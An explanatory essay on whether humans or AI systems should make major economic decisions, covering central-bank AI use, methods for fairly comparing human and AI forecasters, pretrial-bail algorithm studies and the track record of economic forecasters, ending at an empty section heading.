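# Should humans alone make important economic decisions, and how should their competence be judged against AI?

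## What does it mean for humans alone to decide?

A small number of people make economic policy for a very large number of others. They decide where to set interest rates, how much the state should tax and spend, and whether to rescue a failing bank. They have long had help from statisticians and computer models. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that perform tasks people associate with thinking, now does part of the forecasting and analysis. The question is whether people should keep making the important decisions themselves, share them with AI systems, or even hand some of them over. The answer depends in part on both the past performance of human experts, including their failures, and the moral question of who may decide for others.

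An economic decision is important when it is large, hard to undo, and falls on people who had no part in making it. Interest rate decisions qualify even though a central bank can reverse them at its next meeting. In a report on a cut by the US central bank in September 2025, the Associated Press (2025) explained that lower rates can, over time, make mortgages, car loans and business loans cheaper and so encourage spending and hiring. A rise has the opposite effect, and a later cut cannot undo a year that a worker has spent unemployed. In a bank rescue, ministers may commit public money over a single weekend, with no way to recover it if the bank fails anyway. A budget determines who pays and which services survive. Large investments such as railways and power stations tie up money for decades, and a private firm's project can also be important if a whole region's jobs or electricity depend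 on it.

### One decision, stage by stage

"Deciding" includes several jobs, which are assessing the current state of the economy, forecasting, listing the options, weighing the aims against each other, choosing, and answering for the choice. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI and the Fed*, divide central-bank work into four broader steps (data, analysis, decision-making and communication) and note that the later steps often feed back into the earlier ones. The finer division helps because there may be some jobs that a machine does well and others that it should not do.

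One example is the interest-rate decision of 15–16 September 2026 at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets a target range for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, and other borrowing costs tend to follow.

Even current economic conditions have to be estimated. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that meeting, staff economists used consumer and producer price data to estimate that prices had risen by 3.8 percent in the year to August, or 3.4 percent without energy and many foods. The Fed aims for 2 percent. Unemployment stood at 4.1 percent. The inflation estimates also depended on the statistical method. The government's statistical agency was about to change its method, and the staff estimated that this would lower the two figures to 3.6 and 3.2 percent.

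The Fed's staff then presented their forecast, in which they expected inflation to ease over the rest of the year and growth to outpace the economy's potential through 2028, according to Kitco News' *FOMC minutes show the Fed ready to hike again in 2026* (2026). They had raised their inflation forecast since July, called the uncertainty "substantial", and thought inflation was more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall below it. Eighteen officials submitted their own projections, according to RISMedia's *Notes From Fed Meeting Cite AI, Tariffs and Geopolitical Conflicts* (2026). Opinion outside the Fed had been split for weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for late July record that market prices already implied an interest-rate rise by September, while the median respondent to the Fed's own survey of market expectations expected no change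 in 2026 or 2027.

The only options on the list were to leave the range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent or raise it by a quarter of a point. Central banks customarily move rates in quarter points, so most conceivable rates were ruled out before anyone argued about them.

Weighing the aims was harder, because Congress has charged the Fed with both maximum employment and stable prices but gave it no formula for trading one against the other. According to News' *Most Fed officials see need for another rate hike* (2026), almost all the officials thought inflation was more likely to exceed expectations than to fall short of them, and they saw the risks to jobs as roughly balanced; many regarded a higher path for interest rates as insurance against persistent inflation. That insurance would normally mean giving up some spending and hiring that a lower rate might have allowed. But Kevin Warsh, the Fed's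 chair, told reporters that he did not think the Fed needed to harm employment to reach its inflation goal, according to IANS's *US Fed sets up AI task force to guide policy*.

The committee voted 12 to 0 for the rise, according to its statement as published in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Begleittext zum Beschluss der US-Notenbank* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, when staff estimates of inflation were only a tenth of a point lower, it had left the rate unchanged. Three members, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, voted against that decision in July because they wanted the quarter-point rise at once (Federal Reserve, 2026). The officials had the same staff briefing in July but interpreted it differently. Several thought the boom in building AI data centres had raised consumer prices in only a few categories, several others thought it was raising demand across the economy, and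 a few thought it was too early to know.

Officials answered for the choice in the published statement, at the press conference and, three weeks later, in the minutes. This accountability had limits. When a reporter asked Warsh about warnings that people could lose control of AI, he said that decisions about the technology's risks and rewards belonged to other parts of the government.

### The systems in question

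Most AI in use today comes from machine learning, in which a program learns rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. In *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026) traces the advance from narrow systems that recognise patterns to large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next fragment of a text from an enormous body of writing. After developers train it further to follow instructions, it can summarise reports, write computer code, answer questions or give a forecast with reasons.

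*Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out a process of many steps on its own. It is typically a language model with access to tools such as a search engine or a database. It picks a step, carries it out, checks the result and picks the next. A language model alone can recommend an interest rate of 4 percent, but an agent with access to a central bank's trading systems could also put that rate into effect.

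### Four readings of "humans alone"

On a strict reading, "humans alone" rules out AI at every stage, so the September committee could not have used machine-learning forecasts or a chatbot's summary of a report. On a looser reading, AI may forecast and even recommend, but people choose. On a still looser reading, an AI system could set the rate, subject to the committee's veto, or people could set the goal and some limits, such as a maximum change per meeting, and let the system set the rate within them.

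| Arrangement | What the AI system does | What people do | If the people do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI input | Nothing | Everything | The rate stays put |
| AI as adviser | Reads data, forecasts, may recommend | Weigh the aims and choose | The rate stays put |
| AI decides, people can veto | Chooses the rate | Review the choice and block it if they object | The system's choice takes effect |
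| AI decides within limits | Chooses the rate inside the limits | Set the aims and limits, and revise them | The system's choice takes effect |

Two terms help distinguish these arrangements. The *final say* is the power to accept or reject a proposed decision, whoever prepared it. *Delegation* means letting another agent decide within stated limits. People hold the final say when AI advises them, and formally they also hold it when they have a veto. The practical difference, shown in the last column, is that an adviser's proposal fails unless somebody adopts it, whereas a proposal subject to veto takes effect unless somebody objects. A tired or deferential committee will therefore produce very different results under the two arrangements. But a committee that adopts every recommendation without checking it has the final say in name only.

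Few people would say that "humans alone" are deciding when an AI system sets interest rates within limits. A defender of the arrangement could answer that humans chose the aim, the limits and the system, and that people ordinarily delegate to each other this way. Congress, for example, sets the Fed's aims and leaves the rate to the Fed's rate-setting committee.

Economists have also long discussed letting a formula set the interest rate. The best known, the Taylor rule, calculates it from how far inflation is from its target and how far output is from the economy's potential. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson point out that when the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the Fed cut its rate almost to zero, well below what the rule would have prescribed. They cite this to show why human judgement must be able to override models. The episode is a good argument against relying on a fixed formula whose two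 inputs could not reflect a pandemic in its first weeks, but a much weaker one against relying on an AI system that can take in news.

### What central banks do now

The strict reading is already out of date at large central banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) has used a machine-learning model in preparing its monetary policy since the end of 2022. Arce, Klieber and colleagues describe the model in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (ECB blog, 21 April 2026). It uses 60 indicators of inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. Its method, the quantile regression forest, builds many decision trees, each of which sorts past periods into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether wage growth was above a certain level. Each tree then places today's readings in one of its groups. The model pools the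 inflation rates that followed the past periods in those groups, across all the trees, to produce a range of possible inflation outcomes and their probabilities.

ECB staff compare the official projection with the band between the 16th and 84th percentiles of this spread. The outcome should fall within that band about two times in three. If the projection is near the bottom of the band or below it, the model indicates a risk of higher inflation than projected. That happened for the second and fourth quarters of 2025, and in both quarters inflation excluding energy and food was 0.2 percentage points above the projection. When the projection was near the middle of the band, it was more accurate.

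This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers four quarters, the economists who report it work for the ECB, and two of them helped to develop the model. They also update the model's forecasts several times a quarter, while the official projections are updated once, so fresher data may explain some of the advantage. Because the model works by matching the present to the past, it will have little to draw on when something unprecedented happens. Still, Arce and colleagues expect that such tools may reduce the need for expert judgement where experts have been making up for the defects of older models. In that case, the model would do part of the experts' work as well as informing it.

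Cingari (2026), in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*, describes the shift at the Fed as less operational than the ECB's, though the Fed has run its own forecasting model for longer. The Federal Reserve Board of Governors' *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists a machine-learning system in the Division of Monetary Affairs, in operation since September 2019, that combines several methods into a single probability that an unnamed "economic event" will occur within twelve months. Other systems turn text into numbers to gauge the mood of manufacturers from survey replies and that of banks from their earnings calls, and to look for supply bottlenecks in the Beige Book, the Fed's digest of conversations with regional businesses. The Board reports between 1,001 and 5,000 users or licences for drafting, summarising and coding tools. It classes the forecasting system as "not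 high-impact", which is reasonable as long as the probability remains one piece of advice among many. The Federal Reserve adopted the name "super intelligence" for the technology on 30 October 2026, and the Board's current documents use it.

News about "the Fed and AI" is often about AI's effect on the economy rather than its use in making decisions. Warsh has set up a task force on that effect, and Fed staff have begun to model scenarios in which AI displaces workers or disappointing returns on shares pull down the wider market, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. People could do all of this work without an AI tool.

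The Bank of Canada's staff estimate current economic activity from payments data (nowcasting) and measure slack in the economy from transcripts of company earnings calls. Chapman and colleagues, who write for themselves and not for the Bank, concede that most of this goes little beyond statistical machine learning and text analysis. They would keep people in the decision because a central bank makes few decisions, each with high stakes, so it gains almost nothing from a faster answer and a great deal from being able to trace how it reached an answer and explain it to the public. This argument applies mainly to opaque systems, and it would be much weaker if an AI system could reliably explain its own reasoning.

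None of these accounts describes an AI system choosing the interest rate. Central banks use AI for advice, mostly to assess the economy and make forecasts, and people disagree about whether it should do more than advise.

### Who decides better, and who should decide

That dispute contains two questions that people easily confuse: who decides better, which is factual, and who should decide, which is normative. The factual question concerns *competence*, which is how reliably a decision-maker achieves the stated aims with the information available at the time. Suppose it turns out that the three dissenters of July 2026 were right and that an earlier rate rise would have brought inflation down at lower economic cost. That would be evidence of their competence, but it would not have entitled them to overrule the majority in July. The same would apply to an AI system with a better record than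 the whole committee. Its record would settle the factual question, but somebody would still have to argue that deciding better gives it a right to decide.

Nor is the factual question as purely factual as it looks, because the stated aims may conflict. Economists often write the conflict as a loss that policy should keep small:

L = (π − π*)² + λ(u − u*)²

In this formula, π is inflation, π* is its target, u is unemployment, u* is the lowest unemployment the economy can sustain, and λ is the weight on unemployment. Suppose the inflation target is 2 percent and everyone agrees on the forecasts. Raising the interest rate would leave inflation at 2.5 percent and unemployment half a point above u*, while holding the rate would leave inflation at 3 percent and unemployment at u*. Holding gives a loss of 1 whatever λ is. Raising gives a loss of 0.5 if λ is 1, which makes it the better choice,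 but 1.25 if λ is 4, which makes it the worse one. The forecasts are the same in both cases, and no one could find the right λ by collecting more data about the economy. Choosing λ is therefore part of the decision, and someone has to do it before anyone can test whether people or an AI system would have chosen better.

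## How can people and AI be compared fairly?

Even when everyone agrees on the aims, a comparison between people and an AI system can easily be unfair to one of them. An AI forecast made in March will probably beat a central bank's forecast made in January, simply because two more months of data have come out.

### Conditions of a fair test

In a fair test, people and AI answer the same question on the same date with the same information. The tester chooses the scoring rule before seeing any answers, because someone who chooses it afterwards can often find one that makes their preferred side win. The test also needs a naive baseline, such as a forecast that next year's inflation will equal this year's, because it matters little which side scores higher if neither beats the baseline.

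A forecasting question must be precise enough for the outcome to settle it. "Will the first official estimates show that output fell in both of the next two quarters?" is a better question than "Will the economy be weak next year?" because graders could disagree about what counts as weak. The question specifies first estimates because statistical agencies later revise their figures. For the same reason, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, recommends that testers reconstruct historical data as they stood at the time, but this can be difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many databases no longer hold the original 1998–2001 earnings figures of the energy company Enron, which drastically changed them in 2002. A system that "forecasts" Enron's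 collapse from the corrected accounts is using information that no investor had at the time.

Giving both sides the same information is harder still. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research that compares judges with software for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The software uses what is on file, such as age, charges and criminal record. A judge can use the file too, but also sees the defendant, which may be informative or merely distracting. A tester can give both sides the same written summary, which isolates their reasoning but removes information that judges may be good at using. Or the tester can study real decisions, in which each side uses everything it has, but must then work out what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. The second kind of test is more relevant to deciding who should set interest rates,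 because central bankers would also use what firms have told them in confidence.

### Scoring probabilities

Counting right and wrong predictions is a poor way to score forecasts of rare events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time. Someone who never predicts a recession will also score well in most decades.

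A better method is to ask for probabilities and calculate the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance of a recession is 30 percent can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by saying 10 or 50 percent.

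*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 10 percent, the event happens about one time in ten. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. If recessions occur in 20 percent of years, a forecaster who says 20 percent every year is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which years are more likely to have one.

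Suppose that a government decides each year whether to prepare for a recession, and that two recessions occur in ten years. Forecaster A says 70 percent in both recession years and 20 percent in the other eight. Forecaster B says 90 percent in one recession year and 10 percent in all the other years, including the second recession year. Their Brier scores are:

A: (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.05

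B: (0.1² + 0.9² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09

A is clearly more accurate. Suppose that a missed recession costs 5, a false alarm costs 1, and preparing for a recession that comes avoids the whole loss. If the probability of a recession is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5p and preparing has an expected cost of 1 − p, so preparing costs less when p is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. A's forecast is never below 20 percent, so a government that follows A prepares every year and has eight false alarms, at a total cost of 8. A government that follows B prepares once, correctly, and misses the other recession, at a cost of 5.

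| Forecaster | Brier score | Years of preparation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 percent every year | 0.16 | 10 | 8 |
| A after recalibration | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |

A, the more accurate forecaster, gives the costlier advice because the Brier score measures how far each forecast is from the outcome, while the decision depends only on whether the forecast is above 1/6. Saying 20 percent in a year without a recession adds little to A's score but leads to the wrong decision. A's forecasts are on the wrong side of 1/6 eight times, and A's advice costs as much as the naive forecaster's.

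A's problem is calibration, which the government can fix. A gives every recession year a higher probability than any other year, but the probabilities are too moderate: recessions follow all of the 70 percent forecasts and none of the 20 percent ones. If, over earlier decades, recessions followed 10 percent of A's "20 percent" forecasts and 90 percent of the "70 percent" ones, the government can read 20 as 10 and 70 as 90, prepare only in the two recession years, and pay nothing. It must take the correction from those earlier decades, because anyone can find one that fits these ten years after they have happened. Recalibration would do almost nothing for B. B's probabilities are already close to the observed frequencies, but B gave the second recession the same 10 percent as eight quiet years. Paleka and colleagues warn that a test of calibration can penalise useful forecasting, and here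 it would rank B above A.

The ranking also depends on the loss assigned to each mistake. If a missed recession counts as a loss of 3 instead of 5, preparing is worthwhile only when the probability of recession is above 25 percent. Following A's advice then leads to no loss, even without recalibration, while following B's leads to a loss of 3. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts, where the probability at which a defendant counts as "high risk" is a normative choice. The tester must therefore set the losses in advance, as with the weight on unemployment.

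### Which human, and which AI?

"Human performance" could mean the performance of the median expert, the best expert, a committee or a whole institution, and the choice can determine the result. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. On average, participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. The result reflects poorly on the tool, but it does not show how COMPAS compares with a judge who has the full file and the defendant in the room. There is also no one standard judge to compare it with. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) modelled the bail decisions of individual magistrates and found that they decided in meaningfully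 different ways.

The expert who scores highest is partly lucky, which is a problem if the best expert is used as the toughest standard for AI. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three of them will get all five right. A tester should therefore use one set of questions to pick the best expert and another to test them. The same rule should apply to AI, because a developer can try fifty models and report only the winner. Paleka and colleagues describe how a model could also gamble. Asked in 2023 about US politics in 2025, it could assume one candidate would win the presidential election and base all its other answers on that. It would fail badly half the time, but it would be much more likely to rank first than a calibrated forecaster.

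A panel's average forecast is usually harder to beat than its typical member's, because individual errors partly cancel out. If one economist says 40 percent, another says 80 percent, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. Their average forecast of 60 percent has a squared error of 0.16. By this measure, the average forecast can never do worse than the forecasters do on average. An AI system could therefore beat the median economist and still lose to the average forecast of the same economists. A tester who averages people's forecasts should also try averaging those of several AI models.

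An AI system should normally be compared with the institution it would replace. At a central bank, that is a committee with a staff, its own models and confidential information. If a system outperforms the median economist, that is a good reason to include it among the advisers, but little evidence that it would set interest rates better than the committee. Central banks now use machine learning themselves, so the committee's record also partly reflects the work of AI.

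### Outcomes, hindsight and missing denominators

The result of a single decision is weak evidence of competence, though people tend to judge decisions by how they turned out. Suppose a finance minister lets a small bank fail when the best available estimate of the chance of a wider panic is 5 percent, and the panic happens. The decision may still have been right, depending on what a rescue would have cost. Another minister might take a reckless gamble and succeed. Over many decisions, luck tends to even out and the results become informative.

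Hindsight makes fair comparison harder. After a crisis, the warnings that preceded it seem obvious, and few people remember the equally confident warnings of crises that never came. Similarly, once economists know how far the AI boom raised prices, one side in the Fed's July 2026 dispute will seem simply to have read the data correctly. The best protection is to use documents from the time, such as minutes, published forecasts and recorded dissents.

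Lists of famous failures have a different defect because they leave out the total number of decisions. The Fed's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, so it makes about 320 decisions in forty years. Five notorious mistakes would be less than 2 percent of them. The other 315 would not necessarily be good, since a rate that is slightly too high for two years does damage without becoming a famous failure. To estimate an error rate, a researcher needs all the decisions or a random sample of them. Collections of absurd chatbot answers have the same defect, as do the successes that AI companies choose to announce.

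Selection can also distort the questions in a test. Some researchers have used news reports to write questions that someone could have asked before the event. But news reports mostly cover things that happened, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in one such set correctly. Sometimes the date of the test is a clue. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees this question in 2025, in a set of questions whose answers are already known, can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one set needed no forecasting for reasons like this, and that at least 10 percent in another were trivial.

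### When the AI has already seen the answers

Testing an AI system on past events (backtesting) lets researchers check its forecasts immediately because the outcomes are already known. But a language model asked to forecast inflation for 2009 has learned from text about 2009. This problem is called *contamination*, which means that a test's answers are present in a model's training data or search results. Human economists' published forecasts mostly avoid it because they are dated before the event, but an economist forecasting 2009 inflation today would also have prior knowledge of the period.

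Contamination is hard to prevent. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from after late 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's data are supposed to end, but mainly to tell users when the answers may be out of date. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about any meeting that year between presidents Biden and Xi. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date as 15 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because people were already discussing a visit in October. A model may also have had access to human forecasts of the same events, in which case it could match human performance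 by copying them.

Many researchers instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Bank of Russia economists Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether this works. They gave language models the latest US interest rate, growth rate and inflation rate and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the request gave the real date, for example 15 May 2005. The other gave the same three figures but changed the date to 15 February 2030. Both versions told the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures. A model that followed this instruction would have had the same information each time, so its forecasts should have been the same.

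Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 quarterly dates between May 2005 and February 2025. They tested three freely downloadable models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they collected 100 forecasts for each version and compared the two distributions. All three models failed on all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps were especially noticeable around the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the pandemic of 2020. For example, the models mostly interpreted the figures for November 2008 as the start of a recession when given the real date, but more as a warning of inflation when the date was 2030.

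In a second test, the instruction allowed the models to use knowledge up to the real date, and all three failed again. This failure is more ambiguous, because knowing the background to 2008 gives a model no advantage over an economist of the time. But one Qwen3 answer, supposedly written on 15 August 2008, cited the "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009".

The tests show that such an instruction cannot be relied on to remove what a model knows, but not how much the extra knowledge improves its forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev rarely found open references to events after the forecast date in the answers they read themselves, though a model can use knowledge without mentioning it. A model might also react to the year 2030 for some unrelated reason. They checked this separately, and the effect was usually much smaller than the gaps in the main tests, but not for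 some of Qwen3's forecasts. They used one strict form of request and 2025 models that do not reason at length before answering. Newer systems may do better, but anyone who reports a backtest should have to show that the system they used does.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a little contamination matters. Suppose an honest forecast would give 40 percent to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100 percent, to 70 percent, the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of the original error. In the paper's model, the gain is greatest when the outcome surprised most forecasters and the training data covered it well. Financial crises fit that description, so backtests may overstate AI's accuracy most on the events that matter most to economic policy.

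The usual check for contamination is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of it to five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models should have seen the answers, but four still did better on the older questions because their legitimate knowledge was fresher for those. A better check is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of contamination, and no significant contamination in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests can therefore be useful if the tester uses such methods, although small leaks may go undetected.

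The cleanest solution is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as forecasting tournaments do. But each question can be used only once, and economic data arrive slowly. A monthly inflation series gives only twelve figures a year, and a country may go a decade without a recession. By the time there are enough results to judge a model, its developer may have replaced it.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

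Researchers can score a forecast of next year's inflation even if the central bank ignored it. Decisions are harder to score because people see only the result of the chosen option. For example, the Fed raised its rate in September 2026, so nobody can observe what would have happened to the economy if it had not.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem when they studied New York City's courts in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail or release the defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to make the same prediction. But the records show how defendants behaved only if a judge released them, so when the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check its prediction against.

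The study got around part of the problem because cases reach judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose each judge sees 100 people, and the lenient one releases 90 and the strict one 80. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90 and jail the ten it rates as most dangerous. That leaves 80 people released, and the records show what each of them did. If they commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better, and the researchers haven't had to guess how anyone would have behaved. This method works only for jailing more people than the lenient judge did. If the algorithm would release people whom even lenient judges jail, researchers must estimate their behaviour from that of similar people who went free.

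In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues report that violent crime fell too, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Critics have focused on what the records leave out. Judges probably act on information that nobody wrote down, and *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates ignoring this may be badly biased. For example, a judge might jail a man with a clean record because of something he said in court. An algorithm that predicts his behaviour from released men with equally clean records will then underestimate his risk. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who releases a risky young defendant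 may have misjudged the risk, or may think that jail would do a young person too much harm.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reanalyzed the same data with these objections in mind. Ludwig had also worked on the original study. They tested whether any private information, combined with a range of possible aims, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions of who would fail to appear in court. For at least 20 percent of the 25 busiest judges, no such combination could. These judges treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. The figure is a minimum because the test counts a judge as mistaken only when every such explanation fails. It still depends on assumptions about which facts may affect a judge's aims. If a judge cares about something else, such as a defendant's family circumstances,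 the test could count that preference as a mistake. The cases date from 2008 to 2013, and New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

The reanalysis supports a narrower claim than the headline figures of 2018. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, finds that replacing judges with an algorithm is beneficial where they make systematic mistakes, not that all judges should be replaced. The simulations also assume that courts always follow the algorithm. Rambachan and Ludwig describe this as a thought exercise, since in practice judges would still make the final decision.

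Some economic decisions resemble bail cases. Loan officers and tax inspectors handle thousands of similar files, and where files are assigned by chance, researchers could compare their decisions with an algorithm's in much the same way. Researchers can't do this for interest rates or bank rescues, because there are few such decisions and no second committee makes them for the same economy. Acting on a forecast can also make the forecast harder to judge. If a government prepares for a recession and none comes, the forecast may have been wrong or the preparation may have worked. For the largest decisions, therefore, most of the evidence that can be scored directly comes from forecasts, and claims about what a different decision would have achieved depend on a model of the economy.

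## How accurate are human economic forecasters?

Economists' accuracy is easiest to measure in their growth forecasts. Forecasting growth is hardest just before a recession, when a warning would be most useful to a government or central bank.

### Recessions a year ahead

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Its private-sector forecasts are *consensus forecasts*, each the average forecast of a panel of professional economists. Its official-sector forecasts are those the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes every April and October. The paper counts a year as a recession if a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces, fell that year. By this definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years were recessions, or about 12 percent.

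In April of the year before a recession, the consensus forecast was for falling output in only 5 of the 153 cases. By October of the recession year, it was for falling output in 118. The US forecast for 2009 is typical. In January 2008 the panel expected growth of about 3 percent. Its members then gradually lowered the figure over two years, until it matched the actual fall of almost 3 percent.

Forecasters also predicted some recessions that did not happen, though far fewer than they missed. The table compares both kinds of error with those of a naive baseline forecaster who never predicts a recession.

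| Date of consensus forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms | Total errors | Errors of the naive forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 156 | 153 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 157 | 153 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 96 | 153 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 68 | 153 |

In the year before a recession, the panel did slightly worse than someone who had not looked at the economy. The IMF did about the same, with 161 errors in April and 147 in October. The professionals did clearly better than such a person only in the recession year itself, as data on that year came in.

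A forecaster who never predicts a rare event makes few errors, so forecasts should also be judged by how much they should change a reader's mind. When the panel forecast growth in April of the year before, a recession followed 11.4 percent of the time. Recessions occurred in 11.7 percent of all years, so a forecast of growth provided almost no reassurance. The panel hardly ever forecast a recession, but those forecasts were more informative. Five of the 13 it made in April were right, as were 14 of the 32 it made in October.

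Forecasters did even worse in the financial crisis. According to VoxEU's *There will be growth in the spring*, they had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. Nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009. In September 2009, by then aware of the danger, forecasters predicted recessions in eight countries for the following year, and three of those countries did fall into recession.

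Forecasting is no easier once a recession has begun. An and Loungani (2020), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, examined 436 recessions since 1990, of which 291 ended within a year and 145 continued into a second. In April of the first year, the IMF correctly forecast recovery in 269 of the short recessions, but it also forecast recovery in 132 of the long ones. It made 154 errors in all, more than the 145 it would have made by always predicting recovery. When it wrongly predicted a recovery, its growth forecast was too high by an average of 8.4 percentage points. By October of the second year, its errors had fallen to 92, but that was too late to be of much use in planning that year's budget.

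### The recession of 2023 and the interest rate of 2026

Economists sometimes predict a recession with confidence. On 17 October 2022, a Bloomberg headline put the chance of a US recession within a year at 100 percent. The figure came from a statistical model run by Bloomberg's economists, but most economists also expected a recession in 2023, as the economist Scott Sumner recalled a year later on Econlib. Instead, US output grew by more than 2 percent that year. A forecast of 100 percent for an event that does not happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, while a forecast of 60 percent would have scored 0.36.

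Sumner called the profession's record "100% failure", because it had foreseen none of the recent US recessions and had predicted one that never came. That is harsh, since it rests on one country with only four recessions since 1990. In the larger sample of An and colleagues, recession forecasts made in October for the following year were wrong slightly more often than right, so the failed forecast of 2022 is unsurprising, and forecasters' real mistake was being certain of it. The comparison is loose, because An and colleagues count only recessions deep enough to reduce output over a whole calendar year.

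The Fed's projections of its own interest rate are a more recent failure, though critics have exaggerated it. In March 2026 the median projection for the end of the year was 3.4 percent, about a quarter of a point below the rate at the time, and the chair, Jerome Powell, stressed that the figures were not a plan, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Twelve officials expected at least one cut and seven expected no change, according to The Bond Buyer's *FOMC holds rates one rate cut still projected for 2026* (2026). None expected a rise by the end of the year, according to Virginia Business. In late 2026 the Cato Institute, a think tank that wants the Fed to follow a fixed rule, claimed that the Fed had earlier that year seen a "zero percent chance" of raising its rate, but the published projections contain no such probability.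 Each official writes down the rate they would consider appropriate at the end of the year if the economy developed in the most likely way, so an official who saw a 30 percent chance of a rise could have written down the same number as one who saw no chance.

The projections were still wrong. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) shows that the median rose to 3.8 percent in June. In September the Fed raised the rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and 16 of 18 officials expected at least one more rise before the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US Federal Reserve raises interest rate by 25 bps to 3.75-4% range* (2026). In October the Fed voted 10 to 2 to leave the rate there, and both dissenters wanted another rise, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*. With one meeting left in the year, the rate was about half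 a point above the March median. A forecast in March of no change would have been only a quarter of a point out.

The officials set the rate themselves, so their mistake was mostly in forecasting the economy. In March the median official expected 2.7 percent inflation for 2026, and by September the median forecast was 3.7 percent. Oil prices had already jumped by the March meeting because of supply disruptions in the Middle East, so the officials knew about the shock, but they underestimated how much it would raise prices and how broadly prices were rising for other reasons.

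### Why forecasters miss turning points

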